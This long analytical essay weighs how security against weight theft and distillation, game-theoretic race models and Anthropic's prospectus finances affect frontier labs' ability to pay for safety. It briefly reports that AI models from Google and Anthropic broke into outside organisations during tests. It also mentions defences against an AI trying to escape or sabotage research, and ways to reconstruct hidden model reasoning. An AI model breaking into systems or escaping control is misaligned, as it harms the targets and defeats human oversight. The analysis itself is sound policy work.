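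There seems to be no published estimate of how many months security measures would delay research in total, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would disrupt work most. A delay of one month is plausible for a serious security programme, but it is only an assumption for now. It is roughly the time a leader would lose by permanently diverting a fifth of its compute.

The delay from security could also grow over time. In Gan's model, the delay from slower research levels off because the developer keeps getting more chips, but more chips don't help a researcher who is waiting for permission to read a colleague's results. If staff are the bottleneck and security makes all their work 10% slower, the leader loses 1.2 months every year. If followers keep up their own pace, this loss would within three years cancel the 3.25 months the leader gained from less copying.

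### What measures against distillation have achieved

Preventing distillation should take much less of a leader's research time, because most of the measures apply to the service it sells. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers, look for signs that a customer is harvesting answers, and check any reasoning customers send back. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's early evidence suggests distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI says its red-teamers, who act as attackers, used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%.

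These claims come from the companies, and neither includes an estimate of how much weaker a follower's next model will be. If followers' gains fell in proportion to the data, a 90% cut would set them back almost six months, but that estimate is probably far too high. Anthropic accused Chinese firms of collecting about 180 million messages. A 90% cut would leave about 18 million, and a 99% cut would leave 1.8 million, still more than twice the 800,000 examples that greatly improved DeepSeek's small models. That may not be enough to match a frontier model, but followers can use it to improve the skills they lack most.

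Outsiders also doubt that the reductions will last, and even Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of Chinese resellers that offer access to Claude through proxies abroad. Some also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data, so a follower can buy this material instead of running a suspicious campaign of its own.

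Hiding a model's reasoning can provide limited protection against distillation. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning also protects coding skills less than other skills, because customers still see the model's edits and tests. Developers could stop more distillation by severely restricting access to their models, but they would also lose paying customers.

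### Where the rule fails

#### Theft of the weights

The rule works best when followers copy steadily and security reduces how much they copy. Theft of the newest model's weights can wipe out a 6.5-month lead at once, however much the leader had gained by preventing distillation.

On average, a programme that shortens the lead by one month breaks even if it lowers the chance of such a theft by 15 percentage points. If the programme made theft impossible, the leader would be certain to keep a lead of 5.5 months, whereas without it the leader would have either 6.5 months or nothing. A company or government that cares mostly about avoiding the loss of its whole lead should therefore be willing to give up more months than the break-even rule suggests.

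A developer could partly recover its lead after a theft, since the stolen weights don't show how to build the next model. That becomes less reassuring as AI takes over more of the research, because the thief could use the stolen model to help develop the next one. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more as a researcher than as a product.

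Dean reports a strong consensus among security professionals polled at workshops that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops may worry more about theft than others do, but they also know the defences better.

#### Partial security

A company can spend heavily on security and still not stop the follower it worries about most. Defences built against criminals may not slow down a follower that has the help of a top intelligence agency, in which case the security programme shortens the company's lead. Good defences in one area also don't make up for a gap in another. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its main copy of the weights but leaves a less secure copy elsewhere.

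Even so, SL3 can prevent losses, because not every theft involves an elite team. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. SL4 would stop much more, since RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run over 100 standard operations a year, while top-priority operations are rare. The benefits probably increase in steps, as each level stops another group of attackers.

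It is less clear whether SL5 would achieve its aim. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop everyone, in which case the higher levels waste research time. Others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. If they are right, a leader could pay for SL5 and still lose its weights to a determined state.

The rule also undervalues security because it counts only what followers copy. The same defences can stop a rival from delaying the leader by sabotaging a training run. Thiergart and colleagues find that they also overlap substantially with the defences needed against an AI system that tries to escape or sabotage research. Some security spending therefore also improves safety, and a developer that already planned to pay for containment loses less by adding protection against theft.

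#### Scrutiny and recruitment

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check what a developer is doing. Anthropic's embedded evaluators need access similar to an employee's, but the highest security levels keep most employees away from the most sensitive work. Each evaluator is another person who could leak secrets, but without evaluators the public would have to rely on the company's own claims. Security itself is also hard to check, because RAND's SL4 measures include keeping the details of weight protection confidential. A developer could still tell a regulator which level it meets, and RAND intended its levels partly as a common language for such conversations.

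A more secretive company may also find it harder to hire. Thiergart says that an extremely high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not American citizens, that companies can't replace them, and that US security clearances take too long for the industry. A leader could lose some of its best researchers if clearances were required, and some of them might join a follower.

Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because they knew about its responsible practices, and that other companies can adopt its safety methods once it publishes them. Anthropic can secure its model weights without giving up either advantage. But if it keeps more of its research secret, it will have to decide which safety results it can publish without revealing how it improves its models.

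## How rivals' incentives change what a leader spends on safety

A leader that spends on safety gives up some of its lead, so how much it is willing to spend depends on how close its rivals are and how they will respond. Researchers study this choice with game theory, where each player chooses its best action given what the others do. In most of their models, close competition lowers safety. The models differ on whether a great enough danger would make companies slow down, and on whether it helps for rivals to see each other's progress.

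### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

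A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Between companies, enmity can simply reflect how much of the profit goes to the winner, even if they don't dislike each other.

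Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader's is higher than the second team's by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ. It would then win, with a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

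The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. The second team would have to cut its own safety level to 0.15 to win, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.15, the same as if it let the leader win. With a gap of only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.75 despite the smaller gap, the second team could overtake it at a safety level of 0.65 and expect more than four times the payoff from losing.

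A gap of 1 is a lead equal to the delay that complete safety would require. If that delay were 12 months, a gap of 0.6 would be a lead of about seven months, like America's over China, and a gap of 0.1 would be a lead of about five weeks, similar to those between the top American companies. But nobody knows how long complete safety would take, or whether any delay would be enough. If it took only a month, a company five weeks ahead could achieve it without losing its lead.

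The percentages depend on the assumptions that teams trade safety directly for speed and that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. If some precautions also improve a product, as OpenAI's work on reward hacking may, a follower gains less by dropping them.

A smaller prize for winning also makes the leader safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every team to give away part of any winnings. If the pledge covers half the winnings and the teams value the chosen causes as highly as their own profits, enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The leader's safety level then doubles to 0.25 in the small-gap example and reaches 1 in the large-gap example. Companies that care less about the causes than about their own profits would respond less.

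### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, to see what happens on average. A higher μ makes skill matter more compared with cutting corners and lowers the risk. The table uses their formulas with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
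|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Additional teams usually make the race more dangerous because they narrow the gap between the best two teams. In this example, the gap averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

Information about where the teams stand adds to the danger because a team that can see a rival just ahead knows that a small cut in safety will win the race. Without that information, being a little less safe raises a team's chance of winning only slightly, and the team takes the extra risk even in the cases where it would have won anyway.

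Both effects have exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, more teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and they are less likely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Complete ignorance is still the safest case, but companies whose models appear on public indexes can hardly achieve it.

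### When compute gets cheaper

Developers can buy some of their capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance, which raises their chance of winning, and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ.

A and B are constants. The exponents α and β describe how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ describes how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. Safety is measured as odds, so a value of 9 means the developer avoids causing a disaster nine times out of ten.

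If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Safety improves if θ is less than α/β and gets worse if θ is greater. When α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. For example, a developer might start with odds of avoiding disaster of 9, or a 90% chance, and use four times as much compute for each purpose once compute becomes cheap enough. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to 12.7 and the chance to 93%. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 4.5 and the chance to 82%.

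Developers can also change how they divide their compute, so Jensen and colleagues solve numerically for what competing developers would choose. For identical developers, cheaper compute still lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is less.

No one seems to have measured θ for frontier models. OpenAI has stricter rules for models at its Critical level, which suggests that safety gets more expensive as capability grows. If so, θ is positive, but it may not exceed α/β. θ could even be negative for products that customers will buy only if they are safe, such as self-driving cars.

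In the model, a big enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as desired, provided the developer would itself lose from one. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can use its cheap compute for safety. A small subsidy can instead make a disaster more likely. According to Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a small advantage for one developer can be especially dangerous because the others may give up safety to try to catch up.

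Jensen and colleagues find that giving more chips to the most careful company reliably makes the race safer only when that company is much more worried about disaster than its rivals are. If it is only somewhat more worried, the rivals may take enough extra risk to cancel the benefit. The summary describes conditional help as more promising, such as a discount on compute for developers that pass a safety audit.

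### Whether a shared danger slows the race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once the race is under way, the risk of a disaster that would hurt every company gives none of them a reason to wait. Suppose that whichever company deploys first has an 80% chance of winning a prize of 10 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which every company loses 100. On average, a company that deploys first loses 12, and one that lets its rival deploy first loses 20. The expected loss from the disaster is 20 in both cases, so deploying first is better by 8, the expected value of the prize, however large the disaster.

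If both companies held back, neither would lose anything. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which companies deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region widens as the disaster becomes more damaging.

The argument depends on the rival deploying no matter what the first company does. If the first company could persuade the rival to wait by waiting itself, doing so would also reduce the chance of disaster. Tan contrasts this with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the risk outweighs the advantage of moving first.

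Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that companies can also sustain restraint during a race. In their model, two companies continuously choose how fast to develop, and each can see the other's capability and respond. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is less than the maximum development speed of 1. Whenever the more capable company's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk depends on the size of that gap.

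If two equal companies advance exactly as fast as safety does, they avoid the risk but their profits grow more slowly. Pacing in this way is worth more to both of them than racing if

hazard of racing > (1 − g) × growth rate of profits at full speed.

The hazard here is the constant yearly risk that would make racing worth the same as pacing. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both companies race, and safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing is then worth more if racing carries a risk above 5% a year.

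The companies may still race even when both would be better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies race when risk is low. When risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. When risk is high, racing is no longer stable, and a leader does better to stop some distance ahead of safety and wait until either safety or its rival catches up.

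The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because their models differ in how much a company can reduce the danger by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that stops makes a disaster less likely, at least until its rival overtakes it, whereas in Tan's model a company that waits only lets its rival cause the disaster instead.

Frontier developers are probably somewhere between the two. They can observe and respond to one another for years, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but there are more than two of them, and a company that stops for long will be overtaken. Safety in that model also advances at a fixed speed, so the companies cannot speed it up by spending more.

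#### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A company that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a lead before its rival notices. A longer delay before deployment increases the gain from cheating and makes pacing harder to sustain.

In the race model, by contrast, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. They choose only once, so they can use information about rivals only to judge whether cutting corners will win. Companies that compete repeatedly can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace. Such checks matter more in 2026, now that several companies have said they want to pace development.

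Delaying releases may protect the American lead over followers that copy released models, but it also gives each American company more time to get ahead without the others knowing. Embedded evaluators would reduce this problem if they could report on internal models and rivals trusted their reports.

### One company's restraint and a rule for all

Gan estimates how much it matters whether companies slow down separately or together. In his model, companies compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning it. A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all of them would have earned. Three racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that sets the research share at the level that is best for them jointly.

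The 18 months and the accompanying 75% chance of catastrophe are inputs from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing companies choose a research share of 50% and sets the strength of competition to match. His results are the longer period under the common rule and the reasons it is longer.

Each company gains more from a delay if its rivals delay too. At racing speed, a company that alone delays by one more month makes a catastrophe less likely, which raises its expected payoff by about 2.8%. But it loses about 0.25% because its earnings arrive later, and 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win the prize. The gain and the losses cancel out, so it has no reason to slow down. If all three companies take the extra month, each gains 8.3% from the lower risk and loses only the 0.25%, because nobody's chance of winning changes.

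| Case | Research share | Length of takeoff period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three companies under a common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

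The 69 months should not be taken literally. A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and the companies finish only because their compute keeps doubling every six months. By month 69, each would have about 2,900 times its starting compute, so 0.06% of it would be more than the company's entire compute at the start. Gan also leaves out the companies' income from customers and any foreign rival that the rule does not bind. The rule with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine, and it removes 28 percentage points of risk instead of 69 points.

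The case for a common rule also holds when Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, since the rule lowers that 25% to 3.8%. However, his calibration fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of competition then leads companies to choose a research share of 50%.

#### Restraint by one company

One company acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. If the company cuts its share only to 10%, it achieves 30% of the reduction that a 10% limit on all three would bring.

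Rivals may not slow down at all when the leader does. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps anyway, and speed up if the prize is small. His main scenario is exactly on the boundary between the two, so rivals do not react. A six-week delay like Anthropic's is closer to a small act of restraint than to a near-halt, so the model gives little reason to expect that the delay alone would change how fast OpenAI or Google works.

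#### Safety rules that leave speed free

Rules that require more safety work without limiting speed also lose some of their effect. If every company has to raise its safety share from 5% of compute to 25%, racing companies raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving no compute to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with about 4% if the companies also followed a common rule on research.

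Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. In his model, the accord could lower the risk without slowing the race. The model probably exaggerates the shift to a 75% research share, because a real company that stopped serving customers would soon run out of money for chips.

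#### The prize and the shared risk

Companies race in this model because the prize depends on speed and because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%. If each company counted all the danger it added but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall to 33%. The two causes multiply each other's effects, so removing either one greatly lowers the risk. Tan recommends prize-sharing to address the first cause and legal liability to address the second.

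Publishing every research finding immediately would remove both causes, because no company could get ahead and each would take into account all the danger its research added. But Gan points out that the findings would also reach foreign rivals, which companies are now spending heavily to prevent.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company. In every round, a player chose either Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

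The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the players tied, each won half. A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs.

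The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They expected people to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. A player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either. Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but the researchers added that group later and it had a different mix of nationalities.

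The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

Players who fell behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this evidence is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. The result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it failed (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose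 Unsafe again.

Even the copying may not be entirely causal, since each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. If it is causal, it supports the idea that visible restraint by one company can encourage restraint by another, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, so the results cannot show how people respond to a danger they share with their rivals.

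### Whether a concentrated frontier is safer

In most of these models, having fewer competitors leaves more room for safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study an industry with a fixed pool of resources and find that dividing the pool among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, the companies race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches artificial general intelligence. Consolidation improves the outcome in some circumstances.

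Gan gets a similar result from a different assumption, that each additional company brings its own compute. The agreement makes the result more credible than either model would alone. When he assumes that each additional company also adds its own danger, each company may do less research as the number of companies grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

The number of companies may matter less than the gap in capability between them. In the race model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety depends only on its lead over the second team, so a merger between the fourth- and fifth-placed companies would not change the leader's choice. The frontier in late 2026 is already concentrated, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are only weeks apart. Under the race model, they have little more room for safety than they would in a crowded field.

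A leader with a long lead can spend more on safety, but it does not have to. OpenAI promised compute to its superalignment team during GPT-4's long lead but, according to Fortune, did not deliver it. In the models, leaders use their advantage for safety because they know how large the danger is and count a disaster as their own loss. A company that thinks the danger is small could use the same lead to earn more money.

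The events of 2026 do not fit the simplest version of the race model either. The top companies were as close as ever, yet they paused training, held back products and moved staff to safety work. One explanation, from Fudenberg and Koh's model, is that companies came to see the danger as greater and valued pacing more. But the July break-in also embarrassed OpenAI and not its rivals, and companies may have wanted to reassure customers and governments. Any of these motives would lead to more safety spending, so the spending alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

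A better test would compare each company's safety spending when its lead was long and when it was short. Almost no data exist for this, because companies disclosed few of their safety costs before July 2026 and none has held a long lead since early 2024.

More theory or more games with volunteers cannot fill that gap. A volunteer who risks a few pounds against a stranger for 20 minutes is in a very different position from a chief executive deciding whether to postpone a training run. Company leaders answer to investors, employees, courts and governments, and they can talk to one another, which the players in the experiment could not. They also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while in most of the models every company has the same correct view.

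## What lets a leading company keep paying

The money for safety work has to come from customers, investors or a more profitable business under the same owner. Anthropic's finances are the best documented of any frontier developer's, because it had to publish them before its stock market debut in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October, sets them out, and the company added third-quarter results a week later.

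### Anthropic's income and cash

Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled during the year, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The operating result is revenue minus running costs. The first-quarter result below is the half-year figure minus the second-quarter figure.

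| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that compute took 55% of revenue in the same six months, down from 201% a year earlier. Anthropic spent slightly more than the remaining 45% on staff, safety work and everything else.

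Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its later public offering closed at 1.127 billion shares, including extra shares for the underwriters, at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Excluding the shares the founders sold, the offering raised about $92 billion, more than the $81 billion in most headlines. A private sale of shares to other companies added $26 billion, which brought the total to about $249 billion before fees and autumn spending.

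Anthropic has promised to spend much more than that. The Tech Portal puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. About half the total is due by 2030 and the rest by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals without a fixed price.

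### A quarter without a new model

Anthropic has to keep earning the revenue that pays these bills. Most of its customers pay by use, and many can cut their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of how much its sales depend on having the best models. Revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links the slowdown to a period when Claude's quality slipped relative to its rivals. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. But he also mentions problems with how Anthropic retains data from Fable and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls may have hurt too. Nobody has separated the effects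 of these causes, and revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

Suppose Anthropic withholds its next model for three months and would otherwise have added another $5.4 billion in sales. The table compares this lost revenue with the cash the company held before the debut and with $17.5 billion, a quarter of the compute payments due over 12 months.

| Effect on sales | Revenue lost | Share of September cash | Share of the quarter's compute payments |
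|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stops | $5.4 billion | 4% | 31% |
| Growth stops and a tenth of existing sales disappear | $7.1 billion | 5% | 41% |
| Growth stops and half of existing sales disappear | $13.9 billion | 11% | 80% |

Anthropic could afford any of these. Even if growth resumed a quarter late and sales stayed $5.4 billion a quarter below plan for a year, it would lose $21.6 billion, less than a tenth of its cash after the debut.

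The first row may already be too pessimistic. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter because its other models kept selling. A company with a weaker range of models, or whose rivals had just released something much better, would be less protected against losing revenue during such a delay.

A long stagnation is much more dangerous than a single late model. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level and non-compute costs stayed at their first-half level, Anthropic could meet its commitments but would have only about $20 billion left by the end of 2030. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the money would run out in the autumn of 2029. These estimates exclude the possible payments outside the total. They assume that payments are spread evenly over each period and that Anthropic raises no more capital and cancels no contracts.

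### How compute contracts limit the freedom to slow down

Anthropic signs long contracts before it knows how much customers will use, because otherwise it can't be sure of getting enough chips. Waiting is also expensive. Rijo reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for donations and on $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which the company says costs significantly more than the same compute under a multi-year contract. If the short-term price was 50% higher, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra, which alone would explain the loss.

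A developer that pays more to rent chips by the month can return some of them when it slows down, and the savings offset part of its lost revenue. Under a fixed contract, it owes the full bill and has less revenue to cover it. Reuters reported that about 80% of an earlier $518 billion spending plan was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

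Being able to cancel a compute contract does little to lower the cost of a short delay. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to the prospectus quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but that is about twice as long as a six-week delay, during which the capacity would cost about $4.3 billion. A company that cancelled would also risk losing the chips to a rival.

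Fixed compute contracts push a developer to keep growing. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its compute spending, compared with $68 billion at its third-quarter rate. If growth depends on better models, each new contract gives the company another reason to release them on time.

The contracts make safety work easier in one way. When Anthropic postpones a training run, it has already paid for the chips the run would have used, so it can do alignment research on them without spending more cash. It gives up only what the chips would have earned from customers or contributed to other models. This helps with a delay of weeks, but it doesn't cover the cost of a delay of years.

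### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, The Information reported that OpenAI had first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of around −122%, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic's margin in the same quarter was about −35%. Augment warns that the two companies may define these figures differently, and OpenAI's are unaudited. In June, PitchBook (2026) put the ratio of capital efficiency, based on annual recurring revenue, at 0.37 for Anthropic and 0.16 for OpenAI.

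OpenAI's commitments also looked heavier when its leaders last described them in detail. In November 2025, Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year, which is nearly eight times OpenAI's annualized first-quarter revenue. In September 2025, The Information reported that the company expected to burn about $115 billion in cash through 2029. Both figures are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to what OpenAI owes now.

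A company in that position depends on investors to keep paying. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI doesn't plan to go public before 2027. Altman has said that OpenAI delayed its listing to address safety concerns, Business Today reports. If so, the delay is a cost of safety, because it postpones an IPO that could raise a large sum, as Anthropic's did. But a company with large losses may have other reasons to wait.

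Google can pay for AI with profits from search advertising, which continue even when a new Gemini model is late. At the end of June, it was one of two companies outside banking with more cash than Anthropic, according to Understanding AI. Google also makes money when Anthropic succeeds, because it owns a stake worth more than $100 billion and supplies cloud services to which Anthropic has committed about $121 billion. Even so, its advertising business doesn't cover everything. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

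Google could probably hold back a model the longest of the three, but it showed little sign of wanting to in the autumn. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out. It also did not disclose until September, after The Wall Street Journal inquired, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google's managers have to justify spending advertising profits on AI rather than on other things, which may be harder if the models come out late.

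### Investors, staff and control

Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, Scripps News reports. The company would now have to sell 3.8% of itself to raise $50 billion, up from 2.5% at the higher value. That is still a small stake, and the fall doesn't reduce the cash Anthropic already has. But a falling price also makes shares less attractive as pay.

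Some investors have a direct interest in Anthropic moving fast. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the shares in the private sale, and all of them make chips or rent out computing capacity. They profit when Anthropic buys more compute, so they might be less willing to finance it if it planned to buy less.

Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to speed up. Its founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A board that gives up profit for safety can cite this duty if shareholders complain.

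The same rules don't oblige the board to choose safety. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so much depends on what they want. On the day of the debut, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and release and not to bend to "business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

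The prospectus is more cautious. In Mowshowitz's reading, it presents pacing as something the whole industry must do and warns that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. The six-week delay goes somewhat further than that reading suggests. A delay long enough to put the compute payments in doubt would test the governance better, because it would also put the founders' fortunes and the employees' shares at risk.

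### Whether safety spending pays for itself

Amodei has long argued that safety can help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls this a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development can succeed commercially and competition pushes others to copy it. If he is right, some safety spending brings in money that helps pay for the rest.

The most direct evidence concerns recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and Amodei asks those who came for a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Nobody has published acceptance rates or salaries that would show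 how much Anthropic's reputation for responsibility is worth, including whether it lets the company hire researchers for less than its rivals pay.

The evidence about customers is weaker. Amodei says only that they sometimes respond in a similar way. Axios credits Anthropic's early lead largely to its focus on business customers, who may care more about safety than individuals do. But businesses also buy Claude because it writes good code, and total sales don't show how much each reason contributes.

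The aftermath of the summer's incidents is some evidence against safety having a large effect on revenue. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, and its revenue for that quarter still grew by 47%. Customers may not have cared, or they may have seen no safer supplier, since OpenAI, Meta and Google all had similar incidents. If customers saw no safer supplier, safety might increase revenue much more for a company that avoided an incident while its rivals had one.

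Preventing an incident can also save money directly. A two-week halt in sales would cost Anthropic about $2.6 billion at its third-quarter rate. A safety programme that cost $100 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a halt by about four percentage points. The rarer such halts are, the larger that reduction is in relative terms. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mostly interrupted research, so they don't show what a halt in sales would cost.

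Liability would make prevention more valuable to AI developers, because they would avoid paying damages as well as losing sales. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. A catastrophe could cause far more damage than a company can pay for, and any harm beyond that point wouldn't increase what it pays.

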